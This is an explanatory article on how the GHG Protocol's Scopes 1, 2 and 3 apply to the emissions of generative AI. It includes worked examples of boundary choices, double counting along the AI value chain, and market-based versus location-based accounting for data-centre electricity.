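# Carbon accounting for generative AI under Scopes 1, 2 and 3

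## Greenhouse gas inventories and the life of a generative model

Carbon accounting measures the greenhouse gases that an organisation, a product or an activity causes. For generative AI, software that produces text, code or pictures on request, it has to cover the factories that make the chips, the data centres that train and run the models, and the offices where people use them. Most companies that keep such accounts sort their emissions into three scopes, which roughly cover the fuel they burn, the power they buy, and everything else.

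The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) created the scopes. The World Resources Institute, an American environmental organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a Geneva-based coalition of companies, launched the partnership in 1998. It published its first corporate standard in September 2001. Companies still use the second edition, *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2004), along with the *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011) and guidance on Scope 2 from 2015.

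The partnership cannot compel anyone to report. Its influence comes from the platforms and regulators that have built on its rules. More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental data in 2025 through CDP, a voluntary disclosure platform, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). The international accounting standard on climate disclosure (IFRS S2), the European Union's reporting standards and California's reporting programme also rely on GHG Protocol's standards. On 29 July GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it will merge its corporate standards with the one kept by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and release a draft for public comment in the second quarter of 2027. Terrascope, a carbon-accounting vendor, gives the end of 2028 as the target for the final version,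 and the existing rules apply until then.

### How an inventory works

A company's inventory is its account of the greenhouse gases it caused in one year. Few of the numbers in it come from a sensor on a chimney. For most of them somebody multiplies:

emissions = activity data × emission factor × global warming potential

Activity data measure how much of something was done or bought, in units such as litres of fuel, kilowatt-hours or euros. The emission factor is the amount of each gas released per unit of activity. Global warming potential is the warming a kilogram of a gas causes over a hundred years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Multiplying by it converts each gas into a single unit, carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). Methane has a potential of about 28, so an accountant records a leak of 100 kilograms as 2.8 tonnes of CO2e. Many published emission factors are already in CO2e,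 which makes this conversion unnecessary.

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a software firm burns 10,000 litres of diesel in its backup generators, which emits 27 tonnes of CO2e at 2.7 kg per litre. It buys 2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity for its servers, which adds 800 tonnes at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. It also spends 1 million euros on computing services from another company, which adds 100 tonnes at 0.1 kg per euro. All three figures are calculated the same way, but they are not equally reliable. The electricity figure is based on a metered quantity, while the computing services figure assumes that a euro spent with this supplier causes the same emissions as an average euro spent in the sector. GHG Protocol cautions that spending may correlate poorly with emissions.

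The firm's three lines also fall into three different scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, which here means the diesel. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys and consumes. These emissions occur at a power station that someone else owns, and companies have two methods for counting them. The location-based method uses the local grid's average, and the market-based method uses what the company has contracted for. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions along the value chain, which here means those from the computing services.

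Scope 3 has fifteen numbered categories. Eight are upstream and mostly cover what the company buys, while the other seven are downstream and mostly cover what it sells. Six of the fifteen matter most for AI.

| Scope 3 category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purchased goods and services | Everything emitted in producing a purchase, up to the moment the buyer receives it (cradle-to-gate) | Paid access to a model over the internet |
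| 2. Capital goods | The same, for buildings and long-lived equipment | Servers |
| 3. Fuel- and energy-related activities | Extracting and moving the fuel behind the company's energy, and electricity lost in the grid | Gas wells that supply a data centre's power station |
| 8. Upstream leased assets | Running assets that the company rents, if its Scopes 1 and 2 leave them out | A rented data-centre hall |
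| 11. Use of sold products | Running the product after sale, over its whole expected life | Chips sold to a data-centre operator |
| 13. Downstream leased assets | Running assets that the company owns and rents to others | Servers let to a customer who operates them |

Under the rules for these categories, one year's inventory can contain emissions from earlier years and forecasts of later ones. Financial accountants depreciate a machine over its working life, but in Category 2 the GHG Protocol requires a company to report all the emissions from making it in the year of purchase. A company that fills a new data centre with servers will therefore report a jump in emissions and then perhaps a fall, regardless of how its use of machines changed. Under Category 11, a carmaker that sells a million cars with an expected life of ten years reports all ten years of exhaust at once, although most of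 it has not yet been emitted. The GHG Protocol lists data centres and web-based software among the products whose energy in use a seller must count in this category.

The categories also differ in how much of the supply chain they cover. Category 1 includes emissions as far back as mining, while Categories 8 and 13, the two for leased assets, require only the emissions from running the asset and make those from manufacturing it optional. A firm that treats its rented servers as a purchased service should therefore include a share of the emissions from building them, but may leave that share out if it treats the servers as leased.

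The scopes do not overlap within one company's inventory, but they overlap between companies by design. In an example from the GHG Protocol, a mine emits 5 tonnes of CO2e in producing coal. A power station burns the coal, emitting 100 tonnes and generating 100 megawatt-hours. The grid company loses 10 of these in its wires, and a consumer uses the remaining 90. The consumer reports 90 tonnes in Scope 2 and 15 in Category 3, of which 10 are for the electricity lost in the wires and 5 are for the mining. The mine reports its own 5 tonnes in Scope 1 and the 100 from burning its coal in Category 11. Each of the four companies reports a total of 105 tonnes, which is everything the chain emitted, so their inventories add up to 420 tonnes. Only the sum of their Scope 1 emissions equals the 105 tonnes actually emitted.

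GHG Protocol defends the overlap on the ground that each company can cut the same emission in its own way, the generator by changing its fuel and the consumer by using less. That is reasonable as long as nobody adds Scope 3 figures across companies to get an industry total. GHG Protocol also advises against using the figures to compare companies, because they can differ as a result of method or company structure. Many companies have no Scope 3 figure to compare, since the 2004 standard requires reporting of Scopes 1 and 2 but makes Scope 3 optional. A company that also claims to follow the 2011 standard must report Scope 3. The working proposals in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would extend that requirement to everyone who follows the corporate standard.

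### Where a company ends

A company has to decide which operations count as its own before it can separate direct emissions from indirect ones. Climate Leaders, an earlier US Environmental Protection Agency programme, told its members that the answer is the same under any rule if a company wholly owns everything it runs. Joint ventures, partly owned subsidiaries and leases are harder, and data centres involve many of these arrangements.

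GHG Protocol offers three ways to draw the organisational boundary. Under equity share, a company counts each operation's emissions in proportion to the share it owns. Under financial control, it counts all emissions from operations whose finances it controls and none from the rest, though partners who share financial control divide the emissions. Under operational control, it counts all emissions from operations whose working policies it sets. In an example by GHG Protocol, a fictitious chemicals group owns 83 percent of a subsidiary, which owns half of a joint venture that the other partner runs. The group counts 41.5 percent of the venture's emissions under equity share, 50 percent under financial control and none under operational control.

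A complete inventory includes the emissions left outside the boundary under Scope 3. For a part-owned operation, they fall in Category 15 (investments), in proportion to the company's share. Suppose companies A and B jointly own a data centre whose electricity causes 40,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. A owns 40 percent and operates the site, and B owns 60 percent and has financial control.

| Approach | Company A | Company B |
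|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 16,000 t in Scope 2 | 24,000 t in Scope 2 |
| Financial control | 16,000 t in Scope 3 | 40,000 t in Scope 2 |
| Operational control | 40,000 t in Scope 2 | 24,000 t in Scope 3 |

The physical facts are the same in every row. The GHG Protocol promises no double counting within Scopes 1 and 2, but this holds only if both owners choose the same approach. If A chooses operational control and B financial control, each reports the full 40,000 tonnes in Scope 2. If they choose the other way round, neither reports any of it there, and the data centre does not appear in either owner's Scope 1 or 2 figures.

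Operational control is the most common choice, according to the US EPA, because it tends to match what an organisation feels responsible for. The GHG Protocol's revision proposals of December 2025 would abolish equity share, recommend financial control and keep operational control as an option. Companies that depart from the recommendation would have to disclose more.

### Inventories and life-cycle assessments

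An inventory covers one company for one year, while a life-cycle assessment covers one product from the extraction of its raw materials to its disposal, however many companies and years that takes. A life-cycle assessment usually counts water, toxicity and land use as well as greenhouse gases. If it counts only greenhouse gases, the result is what most people call a product's carbon footprint. Both kinds of account draw on the same data, and GHG Protocol notes that the life-cycle emissions of all a company's products, plus extras such as commuting, should come close to the sum of its three scopes. But an investor who wants to know how exposed a cloud company is to a carbon price needs the inventory, while someone who wants to know the emissions from having a model summarise a document needs the life-cycle figure.

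Corporate inventories and life-cycle assessments treat one-off emissions very differently. If making a server caused 3 tonnes of CO2e, the buyer's inventory would include all 3 tonnes in the year of purchase and none in later years. A life-cycle assessment would amortise them, spreading them over every request the server answers before it is scrapped. For 300 million requests, that comes to 0.01 grams each. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of methods for measuring AI's footprint, describes the same treatment for training, in which training emissions are divided by all the requests the model will ever answer and the result is added to the emissions of answering one. That total number of requests is a forecast, which nobody can check until the model is retired.

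Studies of AI often use the scopes alongside a second division. Kim and colleagues, for example, distinguish embodied emissions (from making, installing and disposing of hardware and buildings) from operational emissions (from running them). These categories do not correspond directly to the scopes. Emissions from the electricity used in a training run are operational whoever pays for it, but they fall under Scope 2 for a developer with its own data centre and Scope 3 for one that rents. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) assigns a dominant scope to each phase of a model's life. This is harmless as a rough guide, but the scope of a phase depends on which company is reporting. Emissions from manufacturing a chip fall under Scopes 1 and 2 for the manufacturer and Scope 3 for everybody who buys from it.

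### From chip factory to retirement

A generative model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Its life cycle starts before the file exists, when manufacturers make the servers, memory, network equipment and accelerators, the specialised chips (GPUs or TPUs) on which developers train and run models. The next stage is the construction of the data centre, including its cooling and power supply. Both stages produce embodied emissions, and the equipment and data centres usually serve many models.

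Developers next experiment with designs and settings on smaller runs, some of which fail, and prepare data. Once they settle on a design, they carry out the final training run, in which thousands of accelerators may run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model predicts its training data well. Shorter rounds of fine-tuning then adapt it to particular tasks. Including the experiments makes a considerable difference to a published "training footprint". Kim and colleagues found that some estimates cover only a single run, while others add the search for good settings, the failed runs and the data preparation.

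For any of this computing the electricity is roughly

energy = power × running time × PUE

where PUE, power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers comes with another 0.2 for cooling and for losses in power conversion and distribution. A thousand accelerators that each draw one kilowatt on average, their share of the server included, use 720,000 kilowatt-hours in thirty days. With that PUE the site uses 864,000, and at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour the run causes about 346 tonnes of CO2e. Much depends on where the meter sits. A reading from the accelerators alone misses the processors, memory, storage and network, which a reading for the whole server or building would catch.

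After training, a model enters deployment, the period in which people use it. Computing a trained model's answer to a request is called inference. A language model reads the request and writes its answer in tokens, which are pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It computes the answer one token at a time, so a long answer generally takes more energy than a short one. Providers also mostly bill by the token, which makes tokens a natural form of activity data.

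A single inference uses little energy, but every request adds another for as long as the model is in service. Bahi and colleagues conclude from earlier work that inference can rival or exceed the energy of training over a model's life. They add that agents, systems that call a model repeatedly to finish one task, can multiply the energy of a single answer by ten or far more, depending on the number of calls. Kim and colleagues repeat an estimate that inference may make up over 90 percent of the computing for large language models. Neither review includes its own measurements, and Kim and colleagues point out that companies do not disclose energy data systematically, so the share is uncertain. It is easier to accept that inference's share grows over a model's life, because training ends while use keeps growing with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

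The last stage is retirement, which happens separately for the model and its hardware. A developer may withdraw a model within a year or two but keep using the same accelerators to run its successor. Scrapping the hardware produces emissions later, and by then they cannot be clearly attributed to any single model.

None of these stages fits neatly into an inventory, because the scopes classify emissions by company and a model's life spans several companies. Kim and colleagues note that GHG Protocol still has no guidance written for AI, so accountants have to apply its general categories. For example, the electricity a rented server uses to answer a bank clerk's question may be Scope 2 for the company that operates the server, and Scope 3 for both the developer that rents it and the bank. Adding the three entries would count the same electricity three times. The operator's Scope 2 figure alone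 doesn't show the model's share, because it covers everything the company's data centres did that year.

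## Which company counts which emissions

The scope of an emission depends on which company reports it, so companies along the value chain classify the emissions from a model's chips, buildings and electricity differently.

| Company | Chips and servers | Data-centre building | Training electricity | Inference electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Scopes 1 and 2, or Category 1 if another firm manufactures | None | Category 11, as a forecast | Category 11, as a forecast |
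| Data-centre landlord | None (the tenant's) | Category 2 | Scope 2 or Category 13 | Scope 2 or Category 13 |
| Cloud provider with its own sites | Category 2 | Category 2 | Scope 2 | Scope 2 |
| Developer with its own data centres | Category 2 | Category 2 | Scope 2 | Scope 2 |
| Developer that rents cloud service | Share in Category 1 | Share in Category 1 | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Developer that leases a hall for its own servers | Category 2 | Optional in Category 8 | Scope 2 or Category 8 | Scope 2 or Category 8 |
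| Software firm that builds on the model | Share in Category 1 | Share in Category 1 | Share in Category 1 | Category 1 (some firms use Category 11) |
| Business customer | Share in Category 1 | Share in Category 1 | Share in Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Category 2 | Category 2 | Share in Category 1 | Scope 2 |
| Private user | No inventory | No inventory | No inventory | No inventory |

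### Along the supply chain

A company that makes chips in its own factory counts the factory's fuel and electricity in Scopes 1 and 2. Many chip companies design chips but pay another firm to make them, so they count the factory's emissions under Scope 3, Category 1. The company that sells the chips also counts emissions from the electricity the chips are expected to use over their lifetime, under Category 11. An accelerator that draws one kilowatt on average for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which produces 17.5 tonnes of CO2e at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. A company that sells 100,000 of them in a year adds 1.75 million tonnes to that year's inventory, without knowing which chips will train models and which will answer requests.

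In a growing market, this forecast is well above what the chips in use emit that year. If sales double every year and a chip lasts four years, for example, it is more than twice as high. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting* (2026), draft slides for the April session of the group revising the Scope 3 rules, describes an alternative method, under which a company would report each year's emissions from all its products still in use. Over many years, the two methods give the same total.

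The seller also has to estimate how clean the grid will become, which the 2011 standard doesn't explicitly say how to do. For the same session, GHG Protocol's staff compared two ways of forecasting an electric car's emissions over ten years in different countries. Forecasts that kept the grid's emission factor from the year of sale were off by 12 percent on average, and those that extrapolated past trends were off by 16 percent. This suggests that a chip maker would gain little from a more elaborate forecast.

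A cloud provider buys the servers and buildings, so it counts the emissions from manufacturing and constructing them in Category 2. Emissions from the diesel burned in its backup generators and the refrigerant that leaks from its cooling system go in Scope 1. Emissions from all the electricity go in Scope 2, no matter whose model is running. The provider does not count them again under Category 11, even though it sells the computing to customers. The GHG Protocol applies the same logic to companies that generate and sell electricity, which report no Scope 3 emissions for that electricity because the emissions are already in their Scope 1.

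A developer with its own data centres reports emissions the same way a cloud provider does. A developer that rents computing counts it in Category 1, as a purchased service. That category is cradle-to-gate, so the entry should include a share of the emissions from making the servers and constructing the building, as well as those from electricity. The same applies to a software firm that pays for access to the model, and to a business that subscribes to that firm's product.

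Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, gives the fullest argument for putting a customer's purchase in Scope 3 Category 1, purchased goods and services. The customer neither owns nor leases the accelerators, so its Categories 2 and 8 do not apply. Category 1's boundary follows the life cycle of the service, so a figure for electricity alone falls short of the minimum. The life cycle also includes training, though how much of it to count is debatable. Llopis-Garcia includes the final training runs and puts all model development on a separate line, while *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for corporate users, includes training along with idle and reserved computing capacity.

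Private users keep no emissions inventory. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe on their phone, the data centre operator and the model developer both count the emissions from the data centre's electricity. The phone maker should count the emissions from the phone's electricity under Category 11 (use of sold products).

### Leased halls

Some developers lease a hall in another company's data centre and install their own servers, which count as the developer's capital goods. The developer reports the electricity under Scope 2 if the hall lies inside its organisational boundary, and under Scope 3 Category 8 if it does not. The landlord reports it under Scope 2 or Category 13, depending on whether the hall lies inside its own boundary.

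How a company reports the electricity used in a leased data hall depends on the type of lease and the approach it uses to set its boundary. Under operational control, a tenant that sets the working policies for its hall reports the electricity in Scope 2. Under financial control, the tenant may report it in Scope 3, Category 8, if the lease leaves the landlord with the risks and rewards of ownership. As with joint ventures, a tenant and a landlord that choose different approaches can both include the electricity in Scope 2, or both leave it out.

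GHG Protocol wants a more uniform rule but has not settled on one. Its *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a discussion on 16 July of three options for when a tenant would count a leased asset's emissions in its Scopes 1 and 2. Under the first, the tenant would count them if the lease appears on its balance sheet. Under the second, it would count them if it has the right to use the asset. The third would apply the balance-sheet test to companies that use financial control and the right-of-use test to those that use operational control. In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 chose the balance-sheet test, 9 the right-of-use test and 12 the mixed rule, and 8 abstained.

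Several members objected to the balance-sheet test because financial accounting exempts short-term and low-value leases. A company could run a leased hall for some months and keep its electricity out of Scopes 1 and 2. Another member asked what happens when an owner, a leaseholder and an end user are all involved with the same asset. This happens when a cloud company leases a hall and a developer rents the servers in it. The secretariat postponed the question until the group has agreed on the general approach.

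For AI, the line between a lease and a service is unclear. A long contract for a fixed set of servers can look like either, and how it is classified determines whether the developer has to count a share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. A firm that runs such a model on its own machines becomes the operator, so its inference electricity moves from Category 1 to Scope 2, and the servers it buys for the purpose go in Category 2. If it rents cloud servers instead, the electricity stays in Category 1.

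Training emissions are easier to leave out. Category 1 covers goods and services that a company has "purchased or acquired", so a free model seems to belong there, with a share of the emissions from training it. But a firm that estimates Category 1 from its spending will multiply an emission factor by a price of zero, so its inventory will show no training emissions, however much energy the developer used.

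The developer that released the weights has the opposite problem, since it knows what resources training used but can't see how much the model is used. Category 11 still applies even if the developer sold nothing. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions*, downstream emissions include those from products that a company distributes without receiving payment. The electricity that other people use to run the model is therefore, in principle, part of the developer's Scope 3.

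Category 11 emissions are hard to calculate for a downloaded model because the category covers the product's expected life, and a file does not wear out. The number of downloads is little help, since one copy may sit unused on a laptop while another answers millions of requests a day. The GHG Protocol allows a company to estimate the category from assumptions about use, without customer data, or to exclude an activity if it discloses and justifies the exclusion. For a widely copied model, a disclosed exclusion may well be more informative than an unsupported estimate.

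### Category 1 or Category 11

Software firms disagree about where to report the electricity behind their products. Levy and Azim (2026), in *Accounting for Scope 3 Use-Phase Emissions for Software Companies*, find that most put their cloud emissions in Category 1 and few calculate Category 11. They wrote the paper for BSR, a business network for sustainability, using desk research, interviews and a roundtable whose members include SAP, Sage, AVEVA and Coupa. They give no count of companies, so the finding reflects the impressions of well-placed people rather than survey results.

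The conclusion that footprints are very hard to compare does not depend on the exact count. Suppose three firms sell the same AI program, and each firm's customers use 1 million kilowatt-hours a year running it, which causes 400 tonnes of emissions. The first firm hosts the program on rented cloud servers and reports 400 tonnes in Category 1. The second also rents cloud servers but reports the 400 tonnes in Category 11. The third sells the program for customers to install on their own servers, expects each copy to last five years, and reports 2,000 tonnes in Category 11 in the year of sale. An investor who looks only at Category 11 would find zero, 400 and 2,000 tonnes for the same annual amount of computing.

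Those who favour Category 11 want software to follow the same rule as hardware. A server maker has to report the electricity its machines will use, and they argue that a software firm should do the same because its code determines how hard those machines work. Levy and Azim also argue that reporting under Category 1 hides what drives the emissions and how a firm could cut them. The experience of AVEVA, an industrial software company, gives this argument some support. The use phase is the largest part of its Scope 3 footprint, and when it measured the energy use of most of its products, it found large differences between products, types of deployment and customers' configurations. It then asked its product managers where they could reduce energy use.

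Firms that stay with Category 1 say that they don't control the cloud provider's machines, can't get data for individual products, and have no clear standard to follow. Category 11 was designed for physical products that use energy directly and eventually wear out. Many of the software companies, accounting firms and industry coalitions that BSR interviewed saw little difference between the two categories in what a company could do about the emissions. That weakens the case for a change, but it doesn't help investors compare companies.

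The wording of the Scope 3 standard partly supports each side. It lists web-based software under Category 11, which sounds like a plain instruction to report there. But it defines the category's required emissions as the Scope 1 and 2 emissions of end users, and a customer who uses a hosted model has no Scope 2 emissions from the server, only from their own laptop. For hosted AI, the definition seems a better guide than the listing, which only gives an example.

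GHG Protocol is leaning the same way in its revision. Its draft slides for March give the example of a web platform for ordering grocery boxes. If the company that runs the platform buys the cloud storage, those emissions are already in Category 1, so it can leave them out of Category 11. The computing the platform needs on the user's laptop would count as the product's own energy use. Applied to a chatbot on rented servers, this approach would put nearly all the emissions in Category 1 and very little in Category 11.

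The group has not decided the matter. GHG Protocol notes in its February slides that existing standards for digital products are inconsistent and poorly suited to AI, and that AI computing may need its own, more detailed methods. The options include improving guidance under the current definitions, referring to other bodies' methods, and creating a separate subcategory for digital products with rules for storage, networks and computing.

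SAP, the German business software company, classifies its products' emissions by where the software runs. Software on customers' own servers goes in Category 11. For cloud products, SAP uses Scopes 1 and 2 where it operates the data centre, Category 1 where it rents from a large cloud company, and Category 8 for some leased sites that it doesn't control. No emission appears twice, and customers can match SAP's entries with their own. SAP leaves out emissions from users' laptops as immaterial, because the computing happens on its servers.

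Even SAP has had trouble accounting for the lifetime of a program. It has been reporting one year's electricity for all systems in use, but plans to report lifetime emissions for newly installed systems instead, counting the announced end of maintenance as the end of life. This will change its reported figure even if no customer changes anything.

Levy and Azim recommend that companies track cloud emissions and use-phase emissions separately, whatever the standard-setters decide. A firm that uses Category 1 could answer most of the objection by reporting emissions from the computing behind its products separately from those of purchases such as office supplies and consultants.

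### One gigawatt-hour in eight inventories

Suppose a cloud provider uses one gigawatt-hour (a million kilowatt-hours) of electricity to run a developer's model. A software firm has built a product on the model, and businesses use that product. The servers use 80 percent of the electricity, and cooling and power conversion use the rest. A gas-fired power station generates the electricity and emits 400 tonnes of CO2e. For simplicity, the example ignores grid losses, gas extraction and equipment manufacturing, and assumes that every company uses the same emission factor.

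| Company | Where the emissions appear | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Gas producer | Category 11 | 400 |
| Power station | Scope 1 | 400 |
| Electricity retailer | Category 3 | 400 |
| Cloud provider | Scope 2 | 400 |
| Model developer | Category 1 | 400 |
| Software firm | Category 1 | 400 |
| Business customers, together | Category 1 | 400 |
| Server maker | Category 11, in the year of sale | 320 |

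In the year of use, the seven entries total 2,800 tonnes, although only 400 tonnes were emitted, all from one chimney. The server maker reported its 320 tonnes when it sold the machines, perhaps years earlier. If private users sent a quarter of the requests, the customers' entry would fall to 300 tonnes and the others would not change.

GHG Protocol intends this overlap because several companies in the AI chain can reduce the same emissions. The cloud provider can cool its data centres more efficiently, the developer can offer a smaller model, and the software firm can choose that model or send shorter requests. If only the power station counted the 400 tonnes, none of their inventories would show the reductions they had made. Double counting within a single inventory, however, is an error. A software firm that put its 400 tonnes in both Category 1 and Category 11 would report 800 tonnes.

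Adding the inventories together gives a misleading total because the result depends on how many companies stand between the power station and the user. If the cloud provider bought both the developer and the software firm, their three entries would become one, and the total would drop from 2,800 tonnes to 2,000 even though the power station burned the same amount of gas. An estimate of the AI industry's emissions that adds up Scope 3 figures would therefore depend partly on the industry's ownership structure.

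Reductions can be counted more than once in the same way. If the developer halves the electricity per answer and use stays the same, the power station emits 200 tonnes less, and each of the seven entries falls by 200. Seven companies could then claim combined savings of 1,400 tonnes. The GHG Protocol asks companies to acknowledge such overlaps and suggests that they describe the saving as a joint effort. Where a reduction earns a sellable credit, the Protocol calls for a contract that names a single owner.

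A third mistake is to conclude that most of the world's emissions lie in supply chains because Scope 3 totals are larger than those for Scopes 1 and 2. *Myth busting*, by the GHG Management Institute, which trains carbon accountants, argues that Scope 3 totals look deceptively large because several companies count the same emissions and some categories count many years of emissions in a single year. The institute still considers Scope 3 accounting useful for finding the parts of a value chain that emit most. This seems the right use of the numbers for AI. A software firm can learn from them that its choice of model matters more than its office heating, even if its total can't be added to another company's.

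Real inventories would not match as neatly as those in the example. As Llopis-Garcia points out, no provider publishes how its reported emissions divide among its customers, so customers build their figures from the bottom up. Those figures may not add up to what the provider reported.

### Developers that rent everything

Suppose a developer uses 200 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year to train and run its models, and 2 in its offices. At 0.4 kg of emissions per kilowatt-hour, the models account for 80,000 tonnes and the offices for 800. If the developer owns its data centres, it reports all 80,800 tonnes in Scope 2. If it rents all its computing from a cloud provider, it reports only the offices' 800 tonnes there, about one percent as much, and the other 80,000 move to Scope 3, Category 1. A developer that rents also has no backup generators, so its Scope 1 emissions may be close to zero.

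The hardware widens the gap between the two inventories. Suppose the work needs 10,000 new servers that last five years, and making each one emitted 3 tonnes. The owner reports 30,000 tonnes in Category 2 in the year it buys them. The renter's share in Category 1 would be about 6,000 tonnes a year, because the cloud provider can spread the emissions over the service it sells. So the two developers' totals differ each year even when both report Scope 3 in full.

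Scope 3 is optional under the 2004 standard, so a developer that rents its computing can publish an inventory of 800 tonnes and still comply. The cloud provider still counts the electricity in its own Scope 2. But a reader who judges a company's climate impact by Scopes 1 and 2 alone will conclude that the developer has very little.

Members of GHG Protocol's working group raised the same worry about leases in July. One warned that companies could lower their reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing what they used to own, without changing the underlying emissions. The secretariat agreed that this is a drawback of the balance-sheet test. Several members supported stricter Scope 3 disclosure for companies whose main business is leasing out assets. That would help with landlords but not with a developer that buys cloud services. The proposal to make Scope 3 compulsory matters more for the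 developer because it would bring the 80,000 tonnes into the published inventory. The developer would still depend on its cloud provider for the data to calculate them.

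## Counting electricity and on-site fuel under Scopes 1 and 2

Purchased electricity accounts for most of a data centre operator's reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions, unless the site generates its own power from gas. The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance requires the operator to calculate Scope 2 emissions by the location-based method and, where contractual information exists, by the market-based method. For a large data centre, the two results can differ by hundreds of thousands of tonnes.

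### Two figures for the same electricity

The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions rate, so the company's electricity contracts don't affect the result. Reported emissions fall only if the company uses less electricity or moves the work to a cleaner grid, or if the local grid becomes cleaner.

The market-based method relies largely on energy attribute certificates, which Americans call renewable energy certificates and Europeans call guarantees of origin. A wind farm typically receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. A company that buys the certificate may count one megawatt-hour of its own electricity as zero-emission wind power, but must then retire the certificate so that nobody else can use it. The wind farm can sell the certificate to one company and the electricity to another.

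Many large buyers get certificates through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for the output of a particular plant. In a virtual agreement, the plant sells its electricity on its local market, and the buyer and the plant's owner settle the difference between the market price and a price they agreed in advance. The buyer doesn't receive the electricity but usually gets the certificates. These contracts can help finance new plants because they guarantee an income. The current rules give no extra credit for helping to finance a plant, so a certificate from an old hydroelectric dam lowers the buyer's Scope 2 figure as much as one from a new plant.

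To calculate its market-based emissions, a company subtracts the electricity its certificates cover from the total it used, and multiplies the rest by the residual mix, which is the emission factor of the electricity that nobody has claimed. Suppose a grid generates 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) a year, with 4 TWh from wind and solar plants and 6 TWh from fossil-fuel plants that emit 4 million tonnes of CO2e. The grid average is 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. If customers buy certificates for 2 TWh of the wind and solar power, the residual factor is the same 4 million tonnes divided by the other 8 TWh, or 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour.

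Many grids have no published residual mix, and companies there may use the grid average. In this example, the customers without certificates would report 3.2 million tonnes, and 800,000 tonnes would appear in nobody's market-based figure. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* acknowledges that using the grid average this way systematically overstates the supply of clean electricity.

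The rules on time and place are also loose. A certificate should match the time of use "as closely as possible" and come from the same market. In practice, companies use certificates from any time in the same year, and the market may be as large as the European Union or the United States and Canada combined. As GHG Protocol points out, a company can cover a California building's nighttime electricity use with certificates for power that a Texas plant generated during the day.

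### One terawatt-hour counted four ways

Suppose a data centre on this grid uses 1 TWh a year, an average of 114 megawatts. The table shows what its operator would report, in tonnes of CO2e.

| Supply | Scope 1 | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity, no certificates | 0 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Grid electricity, annual certificates for all of it | 0 | 400,000 | 0 |
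| Grid electricity, certificates that match 70 percent of it by the hour | 0 | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Gas turbines that the operator runs on site | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Annual certificates reduce the market-based figure to zero even if the wind and solar plants produce nothing for much of the time the data centre is running. Hourly matching would count a certificate only against electricity used in the hour when the plant generated it:

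hourly coverage = sum over all hours of the smaller of (electricity used, certificates held) ÷ total electricity used

In a simplified example, a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour, or 2,400 a day. It holds certificates from a solar farm that generates 300 megawatt-hours in each of eight sunny hours, also 2,400 a day. Under annual matching, the certificates cover all of the data centre's use. Under hourly matching, they cover only the 800 megawatt-hours it uses during the sunny hours, a third of the total, and 1,600 certificates are left over. To reach 70 percent hourly coverage, the company would have to add wind power, batteries or other sources that deliver at night.

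In the third row, 300 million kilowatt-hours remain uncovered, adding 150,000 tonnes at 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour. If most of that electricity is used on windless winter evenings, when fossil plants supply more of the power, an hourly residual factor might be 0.6 kg, which would add 180,000 tonnes instead. A company in this position may well hold enough certificates over the whole year to report zero under today's rules.

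If the certificates come from plants that would have run anyway, the power stations emit the same amount in all three grid cases. The location-based figure is therefore a better guide to how much grid electricity a company's AI uses and how clean that grid is, while the market-based figure reflects what the company bought. Published figures for AI models also depend on which method is used. Meta has reported both figures for training its Llama models, while Google's estimate for a single prompt uses a market-based factor.

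### Gas turbines on site

Burning enough gas to release one kilowatt-hour of heat emits about 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide. A turbine that converts 36 percent of the heat into electricity therefore emits 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour of electricity, or 500,000 tonnes for 1 TWh. Backup diesel generators add far less because they run mostly for tests. Running them for twenty hours a year at the data centre's average load would burn roughly 600,000 litres of diesel and emit about 1,600 tonnes.

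If the operator switches from the grid to its own turbines, its Scope 2 emissions fall to zero under both methods and the turbines' emissions appear in Scope 1. In the example, Scope 2 emissions fall by 400,000 tonnes, but the company's total reported emissions rise by 100,000 tonnes. Renewable certificates cannot reduce the Scope 1 figure, because they apply only to purchased electricity.

If another company owns and runs the turbines and sells the electricity to the data centre, that company reports the 500,000 tonnes in Scope 1, and the data centre's operator reports them in Scope 2. Because the electricity comes directly from the turbines, the operator should use the turbines' emission factor instead of the grid average. It may be able to reduce its market-based figure to zero by buying certificates from elsewhere. The deliverability rule that GHG Protocol proposed in 2025 would make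 this difficult for a site with no grid connection, since a distant wind farm could not plausibly supply it.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and rented many of them from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Texan company. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. As with a leased hall, a company that rents and runs turbines reports their emissions in Scope 1 under operational control, while under financial control the answer depends on the lease.

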